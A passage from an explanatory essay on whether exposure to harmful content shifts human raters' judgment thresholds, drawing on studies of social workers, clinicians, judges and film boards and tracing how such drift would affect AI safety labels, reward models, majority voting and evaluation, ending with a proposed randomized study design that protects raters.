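| First experienced worker | 17 of 20 | 13 of 80 | 2.0 |
| Second experienced worker | 15 of 20 | 15 of 80 | 1.6 |

The first experienced worker has become better at telling the cases apart, while the second is hardly better at it than the student and has mainly raised the threshold for flagging a child. Both would look equally "desensitized" in a study that recorded only how many children they flagged. Because the difference between them is only two children, a researcher would need many more than 100 cases to tell which kind of worker they were studying.

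Students and social workers may also differ because the most alarmed workers leave the profession. The volunteers may not be typical of either group. The paper reports response rates of 14% for students and 34% for social workers, but 40 respondents out of 305 invited social workers is 13%.

### Clinicians and pain

Researchers can roughly check judgments of pain against the patient's own rating. Prkachin, Solomon and Ross (2007), in *Underestimation of Pain by Health-Care Providers*, reviewed about 40 years of studies and concluded that health professionals tend to rate pain lower than patients do. In one emergency department, nurses' ratings were 54% to 68% as high as the patients'.

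People with no medical training also underestimate pain, so underestimation by professionals is not by itself evidence of desensitization. Comparing the two groups is more informative. *Does Experience Influence Judgements of Pain Behaviour?* (Prkachin, Solomon and colleagues, 2001) found that therapists gave lower ratings to the facial expressions of patients with shoulder injuries than people with no experience of pain problems did. The 2007 review describes a study of burn patients in which nurses with more clinical experience were more likely to underestimate pain, while those with less were more likely to overestimate it.

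These results agree with the laboratory experiments in which watching intense pain made people less willing to say that a face showed pain. But clinicians may suspect some patients of exaggerating, which the review identifies as another cause of low ratings. People who are very sensitive to others' pain may also avoid becoming therapists or nurses.

Exposure to pain at home seems to have a different effect. The 2001 paper also reports that people with a family history of chronic pain rated the patients' pain higher than people without one did. Perhaps they had learned to recognize pain, or sympathized more. A relative usually knows one sufferer well, while therapists and moderators see a long series of strangers.

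Low ratings can also result from difficulty telling severe cases from mild ones. In an early study, the correlation between nurses' and patients' ratings of the patients' pain was only 0.38. Nurses caring for men after prostate surgery tended to overestimate pain when patients reported none and underestimate it when patients reported some. Anyone who cannot tell patients apart and guesses near the middle will make the same errors. So if a moderator rates severe posts too low, an auditor should check whether they also rate harmless posts too high before concluding that the moderator has become numb.

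### Film-rating boards

Film ratings are a long-running public record of how much violence raters consider acceptable. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, gun violence tripled between 1985 and 2012 in the most popular American films rated PG-13, which children can see without an adult. By 2012, these films contained more gun violence than popular films rated R, which require anyone under 17 to bring a parent or guardian.

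Romer and his colleagues suggested that desensitization of the raters, who are parents themselves, could help explain the trend. But they did not test any raters, and the trend has other possible causes. Studios may have learned to get the lower rating by cutting blood and suffering from shootings, which could allow more gunfire without a looser standard. Public attitudes may also have changed, in which case a board that is supposed to reflect parents' views should change its standard too.

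The trend also covers 27 years, longer than most people would spend on such a board. Individual desensitization could explain it only if new raters learned their standards from existing ones. Researchers could test whether the film board's standard has shifted by having current raters rate films from the 1980s that they haven't seen, then comparing the new ratings with the original ones.

### How close these jobs are to moderation

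Moderators usually follow more detailed rules than judges or nurses do, and Leibovitch's results suggest that this matters. Under Pennsylvania's sentencing guidelines, judges who had started with milder cases were 1.8 percentage points more likely than the others to go above the recommended range, but 4.6 points more likely to use the "aggravated" range, which the guidelines allow for worse versions of an offence. Most of the shift towards severity therefore happened where the rules left the choice to the judge.

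The child-protection studies also suggest that the way a rule is written affects people's judgments. In the 2009 report, both cases were designed to show moderate risk. For one of them, 70% of the workers gave the correct rating with an actuarial form, which calculates risk from a fixed list of factors, but only 40% did with a form that relied more on their own judgment. The actuarial form is more like a specific moderation rule, and the other form is more like a loosely worded one.

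Social workers are more likely to face a public scandal for missing serious abuse than for being too cautious. In Fleming's study, social workers who expected more blame if the case went badly rated the risk higher, but students showed no such pattern. Fear of blame may therefore partly hide a loss of sensitivity among social workers. A moderator's accuracy score usually counts both kinds of error, so it may not encourage the same caution.

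Moderators also judge far more items than judges do. The Cook County judges in Srinivasan's data each sentenced around 180 defendants a year, and a TikTok moderator who meets the hourly target reviews that many videos in little more than an hour. The effect of Pennsylvania judges' early caseloads took six months to disappear. If those judges are about as busy, they sentenced roughly 90 defendants in that time. A similar effect on a moderator could disappear after half an hour in a different queue if it fades with the number of cases judged, or after six months if it fades with time.

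Leibovitch proposed showing judges how courts elsewhere had sentenced the same offence, so they would no longer depend on their own caseload for comparison. A platform could do the same by having moderators from mild and severe queues judge the same borderline posts, then showing each group the other's decisions.

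## What a shifted threshold does to AI safety labels

A shift in a safety rater's threshold can affect more people than a shift in a judge's, because it can reach everyone who uses an AI system trained on the rater's labels. How far the change spreads depends on how developers combine the labels and on whether other raters have shifted in the same direction.

### From a rater's answer to a model's behaviour

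The AI company DeepMind documented the whole process unusually well for Sparrow, an experimental chatbot from 2022. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes two main tasks for human raters. In one, raters read an unfinished conversation and chose the best of several possible replies. In the other, they saw a single rule, such as a ban on threats, tried to make Sparrow break it, and judged whether it had.

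The researchers used these answers to train reward models, which are programs that predict how a person would judge a reply. One predicted rule violations and others predicted preferences. Sparrow then produced replies, received scores from the reward models and gradually changed to score higher. Apart from a small penalty for length and a large one for bad formatting, the score was

score = predicted preference + average score across the rules

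If raters stopped labeling borderline insults as violations, the reward model would learn to predict that such insults were acceptable, and Sparrow would receive a smaller penalty for producing them.

Glaese and colleagues rescaled each part of the score by subtracting its running average, so a shift that raised every reply's score equally would have no effect. But a shifted threshold mainly changes the labels of borderline replies. It would narrow the gap between the scores of a borderline insult and a polite answer, and subtracting an average would not restore it.

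Preference labels work differently because the rater compares replies instead of applying a threshold. Suppose a rater scores each reply by its helpfulness minus its offensiveness. Reply A scores 3 (7 minus 4) and reply B scores 4 (5 minus 1), so the rater prefers B. If both replies seemed one point less offensive, the rater would still prefer B. But if offensiveness counted for half as much, A would score 5 and B 4.5, and the rater would prefer A, the more offensive reply.

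In Sparrow's rule-breaking task, as in Anthropic's early project, the person who attacked the model also judged whether the attack had worked. DeepMind had two other raters judge 566 of the Sparrow conversations again, mainly to find kinds of harm that its rules had missed. Having other raters repeat the judgments could also show whether people who have just attacked a model call more of its replies harmful than people who have not.

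Developers also use human labels to test the finished system. Glaese and colleagues reported that Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of conversations in which people tried to make it do so, and that figure depends on the raters' threshold. If a tenth of a model's replies are harmful, the rater in the earlier example flags 23% of all replies with a criterion of 1.0 and 13% with a criterion of 1.5. A developer who tested the model before and after this shift would conclude that it had become much safer, although its replies were the same.

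### Who does the labelling

Exposure varies widely among the people who test AI systems. Gillespie and colleagues describe more than 50 outside experts who helped OpenAI test GPT-4, and over 2,000 volunteers who attacked language models at a hacking conference in 2023. A volunteer at a conference has little time to become desensitized. But companies are increasingly moving red teaming from their own employees to outside vendors, often overseas. If a vendor gives the same people harmful material for months, their thresholds could shift together.

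Language models now do some of the grading too. Outsiders can't easily find out how the work is divided between people and models, because companies do most of it in private and have little incentive to disclose their practices, as Gillespie and colleagues say of red teaming. Meta has transferred about half its moderation requests to language models, which gives a rough idea of the division in moderation but little information about how AI companies label their own models' outputs.

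An AI grader could spread a shift in human raters' thresholds to many replies that no person has labeled. Suppose a developer pays people to label 10,000 replies, adjusts a grader until it matches their decisions, and then has it label a million more, of which 100,000 are harmful. If the grader copies the rater in the earlier example, it misses about 16,000 harmful replies when the rater's criterion is 1.0 and about 31,000 when it is 1.5.

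If the developer adjusted the grader before the raters shifted, the grader would preserve their old standard. The developer could then have the old grader and the current raters label the same sample every month. If the raters flagged a shrinking share of the items the grader flagged, they might have become more lenient. But the grader could also be making more mistakes on new kinds of content, so someone would have to check the items they disagreed on.

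### Three raters and a majority vote

Developers can have several people label each item and use the majority's answer. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, describe majority voting as the usual way to settle disagreements about subjective material such as hate speech. Majority voting works well for correcting one person's mistakes.

Suppose three raters judge each item, and each resembles the rater in the earlier example. The vote misses a harmful item if at least two of them miss it. If each rater misses a share p of the harmful items, and their errors are independent, the vote misses

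3p² − 2p³

With a criterion of 1.0, p is 15.9%, so the vote misses 6.8% of harmful items. The table shows how the results change as more of the three raters move to a criterion of 1.5. The accuracy figures assume that a tenth of the items are harmful.

| Raters who have shifted | Harmful items missed | Harmless items wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 6.8% | 93.2% |
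| One | 10.8% | 4.3% | 95.1% |
| Two | 16.3% | 2.4% | 96.2% |
| All three | 22.7% | 1.3% | 96.6% |

A single rater who shifts this far misses 15 percentage points more of the harmful items. If one of three raters shifts, their vote misses 4 points more. If all three shift, it misses 16 points more, a slightly larger increase than for a single rater. Voting therefore protects well against one person's drift but not against drift that the whole workforce shares. As with a single rater, accuracy rises even though the vote misses more harmful items.

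Assuming that raters err independently probably overstates the accuracy of the vote. If one rater doesn't recognize a coded slur, the other two may not either. In the extreme case, all three always make the same mistakes. The vote is then no better than one rater, and a shared threshold shift raises the share of missed items from 15.9% to 30.9%.

A shared shift in threshold can increase agreement between raters, which developers often treat as a sign of good labels. In the example, two raters with a criterion of 1.0 agree on 73% of items, while two with a criterion of 1.5 agree on 85%. Agreement rises because most items are harmless, and raters with the higher criterion both leave more of them unflagged.

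Statisticians often correct for chance agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa also rises in this example, from 0.24 to 0.31. If half of the items were harmful, simple agreement would fall only from 73% to 72%.

People who rate hate speech often disagree. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), three annotators classified each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, with a kappa of 0.50. Sang and Stanton cite a kappa of 0.46 for two expert moderators.

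Agreement can also change because the instructions have improved. *HarmPot* (2024), which labels Indian social media posts by their potential to cause violence, started with a kappa of 0.25. This rose to 0.53 after the researchers revised the categories and guidelines. They then stopped pressing for agreement, because most of the remaining disagreements seemed reasonable, and decided to publish every annotator's labels. Publishing individual labels also makes drift easier to study, since a majority label doesn't show which rater changed.

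### Labelling the same item twice

Giving a rater the same item twice shows whether their answers have changed, but researchers rarely report doing it. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on computational linguistics and found 56 that measured raters' agreement with themselves. Only one of these was about abusive language.

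Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 American crowdworkers label the same texts twice, two weeks apart. One of their four tasks was deciding whether 50 texts were offensive. The researchers had chosen texts that earlier annotators disagreed about. On average, workers gave a text the same label both times in 74.4% of cases. Two different workers agreed in 68.3% of cases.

Raters with a stable threshold would still change many of their answers if the same text struck them differently on different days, so the changed labels, about a quarter of the total, aren't necessarily evidence of drift. In the earlier example, a rater who keeps a criterion of 1.0 gives the same answer twice on 73% of items. A rater whose criterion rises to 1.5 between the two rounds gives the same answer on 78%, because they now flag fewer items. Self-agreement alone therefore can't reveal drift, and may even improve when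 the threshold shifts.

The direction of the changes is more informative. If the stable rater judges 10,000 items twice, about 1,335 labels change from harmful to acceptable and the same number change the other way. For the rater who shifts, 1,592 labels change from harmful to acceptable and 616 change from acceptable to harmful. The averages Abercrombie and colleagues report do not show whether workers became stricter or more lenient.

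The researchers proposed a way of combining the two kinds of agreement. They suggest that when raters agree with each other but not with their own earlier labels, the cause may be systematic errors or a change in the whole population's values, for example after #MeToo. Shared desensitization could also make raters change their answers together. About 14% of the offensive language texts showed this combination of agreement and disagreement. That isn't evidence of desensitization, because the experiment was small and the method failed a test in which two researchers labelled the texts as ambiguous, subjective or straightforward. Their labels did not match the pattern of agreement.

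*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) has a better check for drift, although it isn't about harm. Two annotators judged whether certain phrases in research papers were annoying, and 80 of the items appeared twice, though the annotators weren't told which. One annotator gave the same label both times to 61 of the 80, and the other to 67. The paper also counts changes in each direction. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, while the second changed two to "annoying" and none away from it.

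These counts are too small to rule out much drift, but the researchers also looked at how often each annotator chose "annoying" over time. For the second annotator, the rate on one group of papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second. The rate was flat within each batch, and the annotator labelled the batches on different days, so a change between the two days seems a better explanation than a gradual effect of reading more phrases. A developer could check safety labels for the same kind of jump between batches before blaming exposure.

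### The order of the questions

Small changes to a labelling task can affect labels as much as exposure does in some laboratory experiments. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Beck and colleagues in which annotators labelled tweets for hate speech and for offensive language.

| Layout | Labelled as hate speech | Labelled as offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 41.3% | 40.0% |
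| Hate speech first | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Offensive language first | 39.3% | 33.8% |

Asking about hate speech first instead of second raised the share of tweets labelled as hate speech by 7.3 percentage points. If impressions of hatefulness follow a single normal curve, that equals a threshold shift of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Repeating a headline about wrongdoing changed moral ratings by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. So if a developer changed the question order a few months into a project, the change could easily hide an effect of exposure or look like one.

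AI graders may have the same problem. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) tested seven language models on 3,000 tweets using 12 versions of the task. The versions differed in whether the models judged hate speech first, offensive language first, or each in a separate request, whether they saw tweets singly or in groups of six, and whether they also had to state their confidence. A developer who replaces people with a model to avoid drift would still need to keep the task the same.

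The order of the items matters more for desensitization than the order of the questions, because it determines what a rater has already seen. But even recent studies of differences between raters often omit item order. *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of how annotators' characteristics affect their labels for offensive language, did not account for the order of items, raters' agreement with themselves or the effect of the labelling itself.

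None of these studies analyzes harm labels by how much harmful material the rater had already seen. The analysis would need little more than an ID for each rater, the time of each label and the severity of the earlier items. Researchers would also need some items that each rater judged both early and late, because a rater might label fewer items harmful over time only because the AI system had become safer.

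### What developers asked about well-being

Some AI developers have asked raters how labelling affects them. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), a study of toxic text, 62.3% of annotators said the task harmed their well-being more than similar work without negative language, with 30.2% saying "much more" and 32.1% "a bit more". Annotators usually answered several times, and the researchers counted only each person's most negative answer. The percentages are consistent with a group of only 53 people.

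Glaese and colleagues cite this result in the Sparrow paper and report much lower figures of their own. In 12 of 533 surveys (2.3%), people who tried to make Sparrow break its harm rules said the task was worse for them than similar work. People who rated finished conversations said so in 13 of 209 surveys (6.2%).

Glaese and colleagues said that the studies were not directly comparable. An important reason is that answers were counted differently. Suppose a rater completes ten surveys and has a 5% chance of reporting harm each time. Then 5% of all surveys report harm, but about 40% of raters report it at least once. The 2.3% figure is the share of surveys that reported harm, while the 2021 figure is the share of raters who reported it at least once.

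To protect the Sparrow raters, DeepMind also limited how many examples of each harm they could see, and raised the limits only if raters did not report an effect on their well-being. It mixed harmful topics with harmless ones and let people skip tasks without penalty. The researchers thought the mixing and skipping might have helped, but did not test this. Skipping gave less protection to people rating conversations, because they had to read a conversation before deciding whether to skip it.

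Letting people skip tasks could also change the labels. If those most upset by sexual aggression skip it, people who mind it less will label it. The combined threshold would then be higher even if nobody had become desensitized. Developers shouldn't remove the option for this reason, but they could record who skips what and compare those people's labels on milder material with everyone else's.

The Sparrow survey also let raters answer that they had not seen any harmful language. A desensitized rater might choose this answer because the language no longer seemed harmful, and the survey would then count them as unharmed. Neither study reports whether raters' well-being was related to their labels, so the surveys are evidence about well-being but not about judgment.

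### A test that would isolate exposure

A developer or vendor could test whether exposure shifts raters' thresholds by randomly assigning new raters to queues of differing severity. One group would label mostly graphic or hateful outputs, while the other would label outputs that broke milder rules, such as a ban on giving medical advice. Both groups would have the same training, hours and pace, and equally difficult decisions, so tiredness, practice and policy changes should affect them about equally.

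Both queues would contain the same hidden test items, which raters would judge in their first week and again every month or so. Most should be borderline, since a shift should appear on those items. About half should be harmful and half harmless, with labels the researchers are confident in. Experts often disagree, so their opinion may not be enough to set the labels. Better test items would have facts that show whether the item is harmful, such as a coded slur with a documented meaning or a frightening picture known to come from a film.

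Raters might remember an item and repeat their old answer. Abercrombie and colleagues left two weeks between rounds to reduce this risk, but most of the papers they reviewed repeated items within the same session. A researcher could also include some new items, using other raters beforehand to match their difficulty to that of the old ones.

The results would have to separate the response criterion from discriminability. The researcher can calculate discriminability as in the earlier example, by subtracting one distance in standard deviations from the other. The average of the same two distances, with the sign reversed, is the criterion measured from the midpoint between harmful and harmless items. A positive number means that the rater requires more evidence than someone whose criterion is at the midpoint. Here are some invented results:

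| Group | Harmful items caught | Harmless items wrongly flagged | Discriminability | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups in the first week | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Mild queue after three months | 88% | 12% | 2.3 | 0 |
| Severe queue after three months | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The mild group has become better at telling harmful items from harmless ones, presumably through practice, and its threshold has not moved. The severe group's threshold has risen by half a standard deviation. Its discriminability looks unchanged, but it has missed the improvement seen in the mild group. A researcher who followed only the severe group would not notice this.

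A researcher would need about 100 repeats of borderline items that the rater initially flags half the time to measure a shift of this size in one person. About 50 of the answers should change, roughly 35 towards leniency and 15 towards strictness. Smaller shifts require many more repeats, so researchers could detect them only by pooling many raters' results.

Severe material may also be more tiring than mild material over the same hours. The researcher could check this by giving some test items at the end of a shift and others on the first morning after a weekend. If the groups differed only at the end of shifts, tiredness would be the likely cause.

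After two weeks away, both groups would judge test items again before returning to their queues. Half of each group could first spend an hour on mild material. If only that half of the severe group returned to its old threshold, the raters had probably been comparing items with the severe ones they remembered. If time away made no difference to anyone, the raters might have changed their beliefs about what is normal or learned a new way of applying the policy.

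People will probably leave the severe queue more often, so the researchers should invite everyone who started, including those who have quit, to take the later tests. Comparing only the people who stayed would bring back the survivor bias that random assignment was meant to prevent.

### How much exposure a test could use

Nobody should assign people to months of severe material only to see whether their judgment suffers. A company that already has both severe and milder queues to staff could randomly decide who starts in which, then have the groups swap. This would share the burden without creating more harmful work. But the effects of the first queue could last into the second, so the clearest comparison would come from the period before the swap.

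A researcher could instead randomly choose which experienced raters move to a milder queue first, with the rest following a month or two later. Nobody's exposure would increase. This design would show whether a threshold moves back when exposure falls. It could not show how the threshold had shifted originally, and a permanent shift would look the same as no shift.

Researchers who employ annotators already limit exposure. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024) recommends no more than three hours of labelling a day, regular breaks, and meetings where people can raise problems, and describes these simple precautions as enough to protect annotators' mental health. That seems optimistic, because the international moderators in Gauthier's survey averaged about three hours a day with distressing content, and a quarter of them reached the cut-off for PTSD symptoms. However, their material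 may have been worse than hateful text.

HarmPot set a stricter limit of 200 texts a week, arranged counselling and held compulsory weekly meetings. It used only its own annotators because the researchers could not guarantee these protections with crowdworkers or an outside firm. A test with the same limit would be fairly safe, but it would be hard to reproduce a moderator's exposure. Each rater would see 10,400 texts in a full year, and a TikTok moderator reviewing 1,000 videos a day would pass that number on the eleventh working day.

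The test also needs a stopping rule. As with Sparrow, the researchers could start with little severe material and increase it only while surveys showed no harm. Raters should be able to leave the severe queue at any time without losing pay, and the researchers should still count them in the group they started in. Counting them this way would make the measured effect smaller if many left early.

Hidden test items require some secrecy, but the researchers could tell raters beforehand that some items will repeat and that the study is about changes in judgment. This warning might make raters label more carefully than usual, but it would affect both groups. The researchers should also promise raters that managers will never see their individual results, since a rater could otherwise lose their job over a threshold shift that the work caused.
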